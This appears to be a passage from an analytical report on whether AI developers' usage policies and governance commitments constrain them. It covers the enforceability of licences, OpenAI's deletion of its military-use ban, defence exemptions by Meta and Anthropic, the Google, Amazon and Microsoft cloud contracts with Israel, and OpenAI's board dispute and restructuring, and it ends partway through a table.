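Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that developers would win many such cases. They argue first that a copyright licence has little force if the material has no copyright, because the licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid. American law requires a human author, but an automated training process sets a model's weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Developers have an even weaker claim to the text and images that their models produce, and most assign whatever rights they have to the user.

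A developer could instead sue for breach of contract, which does not depend on copyright. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose an arms maker downloads a copy of a model that somebody has reposted without its licence, and uses it to design a warhead. The developer's policy forbids this, but the arms maker never accepted the policy. According to Henderson and Lemley, people regularly repost models with the terms altered or missing.

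A user who did click "agree" may still have a defence. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. But in 2022 another appeals court ruled against the song-lyrics site Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held that the claim was preempted because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which only copyright law can do.

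This argument is much stronger against some terms than others. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses that forbid customers to build competing models to be the least enforceable, because they may also violate competition law. They accept that courts may enforce some narrow terms on responsible use. A ban on designing weapons, for example, restricts what users do with a model rather than whether they copy it, so it should be less likely to be preempted. Courts are also more likely to uphold a contract in which the customer promises to pay.

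Limits in a negotiated contract could be easier to enforce than the same words in a public usage policy. In 2024 a judge rejected claims by X, the social network, against a company that had collected posts by X's users. He objected to X imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of people, and distinguished this from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", which is what a developer and a defence ministry would sign.

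Klyman thinks the terms can work without lawsuits, because business customers are cautious and most individuals don't want to make prohibited content. A developer that hosts its own model can also close an account without going to court. These arguments are persuasive for ordinary businesses, but the terms do little to stop a determined user with a downloaded copy. Licences for open image generators commonly prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, yet many people have used the models to make them. Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sued those users. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered to make such images, but under public law. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid than leave it to "private fiat".

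### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

In 2023 OpenAI's policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Defence and intelligence agencies were interested in its models. That March an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the American military and spy agencies, told a conference he expected tools like ChatGPT to help predict things that human analysts might not have thought of. For *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would enforce the ban in this case. A spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

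The agencies could also get the models through Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft began offering GPT-4 to users of its government cloud service in June 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). The Defense Department was a customer of that cloud, and an official at one of its technical offices planned to experiment with the models, according to Tech Brew (2023).

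In a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar in October 2023, Microsoft proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, which commanders use to follow a battle and coordinate troop movements, artillery and airstrikes. In The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024), Microsoft said this was only a potential use and had not begun. It also said that its own policies, rather than OpenAI's, would govern any Pentagon use under a Microsoft contract. OpenAI said it had not been involved in the presentation and had sold no tools to the Defense Department.

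OpenAI rewrote its policy on 10 January 2024. The table compares the old and new wording with the version that took effect in November 2026.

| Subject | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 | From 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Banned, as "military and warfare" | Not mentioned | National security uses banned "without our review and approval" |
| Weapons | "Weapons development" banned | Customers may not "develop or use weapons" | Development, procurement and use banned |
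| Physical harm | Activity with a "high risk of physical harm" banned | Customers may not use the service to "harm yourself or others" | Violence, terrorism and threats banned |

The 2024 weapons ban was slightly broader than the old one because it covered use as well as development, but the policy no longer excluded military customers as such. OpenAI's changelog described the revision only as making the policy clearer and adding "more service-specific guidance", and the public learned of the military ban's deletion from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

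OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company revised the policy because it wanted universal principles that everyday users could remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others". He said it also wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that it had not been clear whether the old ban on military use would have allowed such work. In August 2023, five months before the revision, DARPA had named OpenAI as a partner in a contest to build these tools.

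A ban on all military use excludes some harmless work. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said at Davos that January that the company's military work was focused on areas such as cybersecurity and preventing suicide among veterans. Pentagon officials had identified more than 180 cases in which generative AI could help. However, OpenAI could have permitted the DARPA project with one sentence exempting defensive cybersecurity. Instead, it removed the whole military category from its list of banned uses, which opened a much larger market than the project required. The new wording was not obviously clearer. When The Intercept asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use, Felix declined to say.

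Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had worked with OpenAI researchers on the risks of such systems, saw the change as a move from a plain prohibition towards "flexibility and compliance with the law". She pointed out that much weapons development is lawful, and she expected inaccurate models to make military operations more dangerous for civilians. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new emphasis on weapons would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development in the narrow sense. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the vague wording left it unclear how the policy would be enforced.

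### OpenAI's defence work after the revision

In August 2024, Microsoft and Palantir agreed to offer AI services centred on GPT-4 to American defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was also quietly pitching its own products to the national security establishment.

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes military drones, interceptors and sentry towers. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) quoted the plan's aim of helping American forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the partnership OpenAI's most significant move into defence up to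 then.

The policy still prohibited customers from developing or using weapons, and Felix had said in January that it also prohibited them from destroying property. Anduril sells the Pentagon an interceptor that destroys drones. OpenAI said the deal complied with its rules because it focused on defence against pilotless aircraft and covered no other uses, according to a Washington Post report cited in Kowatek's *OpenAI signs deal with Palmer Luckey's Anduril to develop military AI*.

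The moral argument for this is reasonable, since shooting down an attacking drone can save lives without killing anyone. There is less support for it in the policy's text, which had no exception for defence or for unmanned targets. The companies' announcement, published by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), limited the partnership to systems for countering unmanned aircraft, but it also described a threat from "legacy manned platforms", meaning crewed aircraft. OpenAI would need a different justification if it later extended the work to crewed aircraft.

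OpenAI won its first large contract directly with the Pentagon in June 2025. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* described the contract's purpose as finding and prototyping ways for advanced AI to improve military and internal operations, such as purchasing and healthcare.

A military customer may also want changes to the model itself, because a model that refuses requests about violence is of limited use to an army. The Intercept (2026) obtained a contract document that required OpenAI to test and refine models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. Reducing refusals would remove one way a developer enforces its policy, though it would not by itself permit a forbidden use.

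### Meta's exception for Llama

Meta's licence for Llama banned military, warfare and espionage uses. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model to gather and process military intelligence. Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and against its policy. It also played down the importance of a single outdated model, given how much China was already investing in AI. Because the researchers had the model's weights, Meta could not stop them from using it.

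Three days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American government agencies and their contractors for defence and national security. Information Age described this as one of a series of defence agreements by American technology firms. The contractors included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. Scale AI was adapting Llama for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than China's.

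Meta probably did not make the decision in response to the Reuters report, because it could hardly have arranged work with more than a dozen companies in three days. Given the timing, the report may have influenced when or how Meta announced the decision.

Meta kept the military ban in its licence for everyone else. The ban had not stopped Chinese military researchers, whom Meta had no practical way to sue or monitor, but it was a real obstacle for American contractors with cautious lawyers. The exception therefore mattered most to the users who were most likely to obey the ban, and for them a public statement from Meta worked almost as well as a new licence.

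### Anthropic's exemptions for government agencies

Anthropic's policy prohibited weapons work and some kinds of surveillance, which could have ruled out much intelligence analysis. In June 2024 the company announced contractual exceptions that let selected government agencies use its model, Claude, for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, including identifying covert influence campaigns and warning of possible military action. Anthropic said its restrictions on designing or using weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations would still apply.

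Anthropic now disclosed in its published policy that some governments might have different terms, which made these exemptions more open than a private side agreement. But Anthropic chose the agencies and judged for itself whether their safeguards were adequate, and it did not publish the contracts. An outsider could know that exceptions existed without knowing which agencies had them or exactly what they allowed.

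In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. According to 3DTested, the Palantir partnership made Anthropic the first AI laboratory to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Microsoft and Palantir had announced their classified service with GPT-4 three months earlier, so the claim holds only if it excludes models that another company supplied.

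### Which came first, the wording or the business

| Event | Outcome | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to government customers, June 2023 | Exemption in effect | The offer came seven months before OpenAI dropped its military ban |
| OpenAI deletes "military and warfare", January 2024 | Rewriting | The new wording followed the DARPA work and preceded the Anduril and Pentagon deals |
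| Anthropic announces exceptions for agencies, June 2024 | Exemption with conditions | The exceptions preceded the Palantir partnership by five months |
| Meta opens Llama to American defence users, November 2024 | Exemption | Some contractors were already working with Llama when Meta announced it |
| OpenAI joins Anduril, December 2024 | Narrow reading | The business came eleven months after the wording that OpenAI relied on |

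Microsoft's sales are the hardest to classify. OpenAI did not publicly waive its ban for the Pentagon, and Microsoft had separate contracts with its own customers. But if Microsoft was right that only its own policies applied, the ban did not cover one of the main ways the military could buy OpenAI's models, and the agreement between the two companies in effect exempted those sales, whether or not either company intended it to.

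None of these cases is a clear breach, and in none did the developer turn the business away. OpenAI's ban may have delayed its direct sales. The company said in April 2024 that it had no partnerships with defence agencies for the use of ChatGPT or its programming interface, and its large Pentagon contract came after it had dropped the ban. But the Pentagon had its own reasons to wait. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, said in November 2023 that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. OpenAI's uncertainty about the DARPA work is better evidence that the ban had some effect, because the company would not have needed to rewrite a rule it could ignore.

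Anthropic's conditions are the best candidate for a partial constraint, because the company opened its models to military customers while keeping limits they might not have chosen. At the time, nobody outside the company could tell whether it gave anything up by keeping those limits. They were tested in 2026, when Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons led to a fight with the Pentagon, described in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

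## 2021–2025: Google and Microsoft cloud contracts with Israel

A cloud company rents out storage, processing power and AI models that run in its own data centres, so it can cut off a customer who breaks its rules. Google and Microsoft both sold cloud services to the Israeli military while their standard terms forbade harmful uses. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of those services. There is no report of Google doing the same, and the contract it signed in 2021 largely explains why.

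### The terms of Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and supply cloud services to its public bodies, including the armed forces. The contract runs for an initial seven years. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) recounts an unusual condition, public from the start, that neither company could shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government entities. Reporters soon asked an Israeli finance ministry lawyer whether Google could ever terminate the service. He replied that under the tender requirements "the answer is no", according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal*.

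Israel also replaced the companies' ordinary terms. It posted a 63-page overview of the contract on its public procurement site, and The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* quotes from it: "The Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply". The finance ministry treats the adjusted terms as confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with Google's standard ones, which ban uses that violate other people's legal rights or could cause death or serious harm. According to the overview, however, the government may "make any use of any service" in the suppliers' catalogues. A second document, on other companies' software sold through the Nimbus marketplace, rules out restrictions of any kind, including "permitted use" rules.

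In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked finance ministry papers that included a final version of the contract. It reportedly bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service, and exposes them to legal action and heavy financial penalties if they do. A ministry analysis listed only three limits on the government: it may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is in effect an "any lawful use" term, which lets a government customer use a service for anything the law permits, whatever the supplier's usage policy says, and in this case the law is the customer's own. In a memo, the government described the companies' willingness to "subordinate" their terms as a sign that they understood Israel's sensitivities.

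Israel insisted on this because moving government records onto foreign companies' systems would make it dependent on them. Officials feared that a foreign court might cut off access, or that the companies might do so themselves under pressure from employees or shareholders. Staff protests had pushed Google out of Project Maven three years earlier. Under Nimbus, Google would face penalties for breach of contract if such a protest succeeded.

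The leaked contract also required a supplier to alert Israel if a foreign court ordered it to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel. The supplier was to send Israel a payment that encoded the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations. Neither answered questions about whether it had ever used the code.

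### What Google expected when it bid

Google's staff saw most of these problems before the company won the contract. In December 2020 a Google lawyer told executives that winning would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He warned that Israel could change the contract without Google's consent, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses, The Intercept reported.

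According to a confidential Google report from January 2021, the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software and could not restrict which services or information the defence ministry and the security agency moved to the cloud. The report warned that Google's services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and recommended getting further assurances before going ahead. It is unclear whether Google received any.

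The report also estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. That is well above the value of Nimbus because it included sales to Israeli banks and to companies such as the drug maker Teva. Google was therefore weighing its rules against its position in the wider Israeli market as well as one government contract.

Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google had hired to examine the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. But Google made its full range of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry, according to a 2022 report in The Intercept. To follow the advice, Google would probably have had to negotiate an exception before signing or drop its bid, because the contract gave every agency access to the whole catalogue.

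After winning the contract, Google rated the risk of Israel breaking the company's acceptable-use policy as "relatively low" in a second internal report, reasoning that a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". This reasoning apparently concerned illegal images and computer viruses rather than surveillance or the selection of targets. If Google's terms conflicted with Israel's requirements, the reading most favourable to Israel would prevail. Israel could also extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

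Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons and some surveillance, less than three years before it bid for the contract. The contract it accepted gave it little ability to detect such uses and no right to stop them. This exempted one government from the principles in advance, in terms the public could not read. Google may have won concessions that the leaked papers do not show, but on the available evidence its rules did not constrain this decision, because its staff identified the conflict and the company went ahead anyway.

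### Google's public account

Google has described the contract differently in public. In July and August 2024 it told Wired and TIME that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". That October an employee asked Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, how the company ensured its work on Nimbus was consistent with the AI Principles. He answered that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to those two documents. The Intercept later asked Google about the adjusted terms, and then about the internal warnings. Both times a spokesperson replied that Google had been "very clear" about the contract and that "Nothing has changed".

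Some of this may be literally true, since the second internal report indicates that Israel agreed to abide by the acceptable-use policy. But the published overview contradicts the claim about the terms of service. The leaked contract also prevents Google from cutting Israel off for breaching either document, so Israel's agreement to follow the policy gives the public little protection.

Google has also said that Nimbus is "not directed at" classified work or at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. This statement describes Nimbus's purpose but does not limit what customers do with it. According to Google's internal reports, Nimbus would handle unclassified work for the defence ministry and for Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, while a separate contract code-named Natrolite would cover classified work. Google did not respond to The Intercept's questions about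 Natrolite. Nimbus's customers include Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned arms maker. Israel required its leading arms makers to buy cloud services under the programme, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*, though the Israeli document on which that report was based did not specify which services.

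In 2025 shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, proposed an independent audit of whether customers' military and surveillance uses of its products contributed to human rights harms. The board recommended voting against the proposal, citing its existing oversight and the AI Principles, from which Google had removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions that February. Staff also continued to object. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who worked on saving energy in electricity grids, told Breese that she felt hypocritical talking about such projects without mentioning Nimbus.

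### The CloudEx complaint

In August 2025 a former Google employee filed a confidential complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. The complaint concerned events in July 2024, when Google's 2018 exclusions still applied. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the complaint and the accompanying internal documents.

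Those documents show that Google's cloud division received a support request from an Israel Defense Forces email address. The sender's name matches that of a publicly listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company. The sender wanted Google's Gemini model to identify objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video, and reported a bug that sometimes made the analysis fail. Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the sender told them the problem had resolved itself.

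The complaint makes further claims that the documents do not establish. It alleges that CloudEx was a contractor for the Israeli military, that a Google employee who was copied on the request worked on the military's account, and that the footage related to operations in Gaza. It cites no specific evidence for the link to Gaza. It also alleges that Google broke its AI Principles and, because it had cited them in federal filings, misled investors in breach of securities law. CloudEx and the Israeli military did not respond to The Washington Post, and the SEC declined to comment. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the SEC does not have to investigate it.

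Google denied breaking its Principles. A spokesperson said its staff had answered "a general use question" with standard help-desk information, as they would for any customer, and had provided no further technical assistance. The account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which Google considered too little for any meaningful use.

The argument about routine help has some force, because the Principles were more lenient on general-purpose tools than on custom products. However, the internal tests suggest the staff did slightly more than send standard information. The argument about size is weaker, because the exclusions for weapons and surveillance had no minimum amount. Object tracking in Google's video-analysis service is free for the first 1,000 minutes and then costs 15 cents a minute, so $200 would pay for about 39 hours of footage, including the free minutes.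 Gemini's prices may differ, but that much footage would be enough to test a system before buying more.

Google could learn about this use without inspecting the customer's data, because the customer wrote from a military address and described the task. The Washington Post's account does not mention anyone referring the request to Google's AI reviewers. The complainant called the internal review process "robust" for other projects but said the opposite was true on Israel and Gaza.

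### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender, reportedly in part because Google and Amazon accepted Israel's conditions. It sold to the Israeli defence ministry under separate contracts, on what it describes as standard commercial terms. Its usage policy therefore applied to the ministry, and Microsoft could enforce it.

The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. The next year, the unit began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls in a segregated area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner, put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in a Dutch data centre. Sources in the unit described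 its goal as "a million calls an hour". Intelligence sources also said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft has not confirmed this use.

Employees and others had raised concerns about the military's use of Azure before the archive became public. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review, for which it had also hired an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that the company's technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. The phone calls, however, were stored in Microsoft's own data centre.

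Microsoft's Israeli staff may explain part of this failure. Some were veterans of Unit 8200, and engineers had worked directly with the unit to adapt Azure to its needs. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, attributes the first review's conclusion partly to the fact that the people who knew most did not speak up. It is less certain whether anyone deliberately concealed information. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft investigated whether its local subsidiary had been open with headquarters, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). The head of Microsoft Israel and several managers left in May 2026, and Microsoft France took over the subsidiary. Microsoft's published account of its investigation does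 not mention these departures.

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed the archive on 6 August 2025. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The company said that its standard terms prohibited storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and that the news report contained "additional and precise allegations". The precise allegations probably helped the reviewers, who could now look for a particular kind of use in a particular place.

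Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* explains that privacy commitments limited the investigators to the company's own business records, so they did not open the customer's files. Those records contained evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported "elements" of the press report. The finding is narrower than some accounts suggest. It gave Microsoft grounds to act, but it did not establish what was in the recordings or whether anyone had used them to choose targets.

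On 25 September 2025, while the review was still under way, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. He did not name the unit, and Microsoft declined to say whether it was Unit 8200, according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. The Guardian's sources identified it as Unit 8200. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms.

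Most of Microsoft's relationship with the ministry continued. The company still sells it software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation, and helps protect Israel's networks from attack. The unit appears to have moved its archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about seven weeks before the announcement. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that Israeli military officials told local media they had backed up the data before losing access and that the army's capabilities had not been harmed.

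Microsoft's rule was therefore a partial constraint. Its terms gave it contractual grounds to stop selling services to a customer that wanted them, and it did so. But employees and investors were also pressing it to act, and data held in the Netherlands exposed it to European privacy law. The rule alone had not been enough, since it had applied throughout the roughly three years in which the unit built up the archive.

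### Suspension rights and visibility

| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for the Israeli government | Confidential "adjusted" terms | Standard terms, usage policy and AI code of conduct |
| Right to suspend service for a breach | None under Nimbus, according to the leaked contract | Yes |
| What the company could see | "Very limited visibility", by its own estimate | Its own business records, but not the customer's files |
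| How the disputed use became known | A support request in 2024, then a former employee's complaint | A press investigation in August 2025 |
| Response | Denied any breach of its Principles | Disabled some storage and AI services |

To enforce a usage policy after a sale, a supplier must find out about forbidden uses and have the right to stop them. If its contract doesn't let it suspend the customer, it may be unable to stop even the uses it discovers, unless it is willing to breach the contract and pay the penalty. Microsoft had the right to suspend its customer for years but did not know about the archive. Under Nimbus, Google gave up that right and most of its ability to find out about forbidden uses.

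Suppliers can learn about a customer's conduct without reading its files. Microsoft used billing records to help confirm a report it already had, and Google's staff learned from a support request what one customer was trying to do. Employees may know much more, but their security clearances can prevent them from sharing it. For Nimbus, Google agreed to set up a team of Israeli employees with clearances to receive information that, according to the internal documents, Israel could not share with the company itself. In its June 2026 report, Microsoft promised closer oversight of clearances outside the United States, stricter checks before national security contracts, and a channel for staff to raise concerns anonymously, but none of these measures would let it inspect what a customer stores.

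A later report about Amazon, Google's partner in Nimbus, suggests that knowing how a customer uses its cloud is of little use to a provider that has no right to suspend service. On 16 November 2026 The Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to run facial recognition on Palestinians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The military had told Amazon about this use, according to a summary of the investigation in Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon για να παρακολουθεί* (2026). A year earlier Amazon had said that it could not see its customers' workloads. If the report is right, Amazon knew about the facial recognition, but the leaked contract would not have allowed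 it to cut off the military. Amazon's moratorium on police use of facial recognition, announced in 2020, did not mention armies.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in May 2026 that, after Microsoft's example, other cloud companies could no longer pretend that meaningful action was impossible. This is a fair criticism of what Google and Amazon agreed to in 2021, but it understates how much the contracts differ. Microsoft could disable services without breaching its contract, whereas Google and Amazon, if the leaked terms are accurate, would have to breach theirs and defend the decision under Israeli law.

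A company's power to cut off a government customer also has drawbacks. Berger warns that security agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if companies often cut them off. He also asks where a company should draw the line, since a surveillance programme may use Word or Excel as well as cloud storage. Microsoft's restrictions may also have had unintended effects. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that they were complicating an American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, because the case relied on recordings whose authenticity he disputed.

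Customers who want to avoid such interruptions can choose suppliers that have given up the right to suspend service. Globes reported in May 2026 that Israel's defence ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. Its technology units had already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

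## 2023–2026: OpenAI's board dispute, restructuring and new principles

OpenAI's mission had firmer legal backing than any usage policy. The founders incorporated OpenAI in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit's board controlled the company that sold the models. In November 2023 the board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, but he returned five days later. A year later, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but changed the plan under pressure from two state attorneys general.

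### The capped-profit company

By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI LP, the for-profit arm set up in 2019, capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

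Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, cites 2023 reporting that the nonprofit owned only about 2% of the company. The nonprofit's power came from legal control, because its board managed the business and had to put the mission ahead of profit, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the two. OpenAI had also said that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built.

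### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and announced, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Some of the background emerged in court in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time of the dismissal, testified that he had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

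Helen Toner, another director who voted for the dismissal, testified that no single act had led to it and described a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candour, Lopatto (2026) reported. Toner had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and had concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company. Altman rebutted the criticism of his leadership in his own testimony, Fortune (2026) reported.

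The board came under pressure almost immediately. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, many of whom held a financial stake in the company, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Reuters reported at the time that investors were considering suing the board. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Toner resigned from the board, but Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, was still a director in 2026, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*.

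The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

The directors therefore had the formal power to dismiss Altman, and no court took it from them. They gave way because the staff could leave for Microsoft, which was ready to employ them, and the nonprofit would then have controlled a company with few people to run it. Google engineers had also put pressure on their employer in 2018, using protests and resignations to win a limit on military work, but the threat to resign at OpenAI forced out directors whose job was to oversee the company.

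The dispute is weaker evidence about OpenAI's written commitments. The board did not accuse Altman of breaking a clause of the Charter, and it was not trying to stop a particular product or sale. It also explained itself badly, and might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had given them its reasons. Directors who can't remove a popular chief executive may still be able to delay a model, especially if OpenAI's own safety researchers agree with them.

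The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal position. That formal position still gave two state officials authority over what OpenAI did next.

### The restructuring that OpenAI proposed and the one it got

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would control its own operations. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Altman later testified that only a for-profit structure could raise as much money as OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

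A nonprofit cannot give up control of its assets as freely as an ordinary company can. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", for whom the Charter provided no representative.

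Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring plans in October 2024, when news of them came out. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

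The two attorneys general negotiated until late October 2025, when they agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for the restructuring conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. It also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to profits above the old caps and its day-to-day control of the business.

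This is one of the clearer cases of constraint in OpenAI's history. OpenAI changed its announced plan after officials with legal power over the nonprofit objected. Delaware credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from takeovers. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, after Elon Musk had made a hostile bid, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off takeovers, and keeping the nonprofit in control served the same purpose.

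### What the conditions require and who can enforce them

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's commitments to California, and OpenAI gave Delaware a nearly identical set. Six of these commitments bear most directly on whether the mission can constrain the business.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The nonprofit; the attorneys general |
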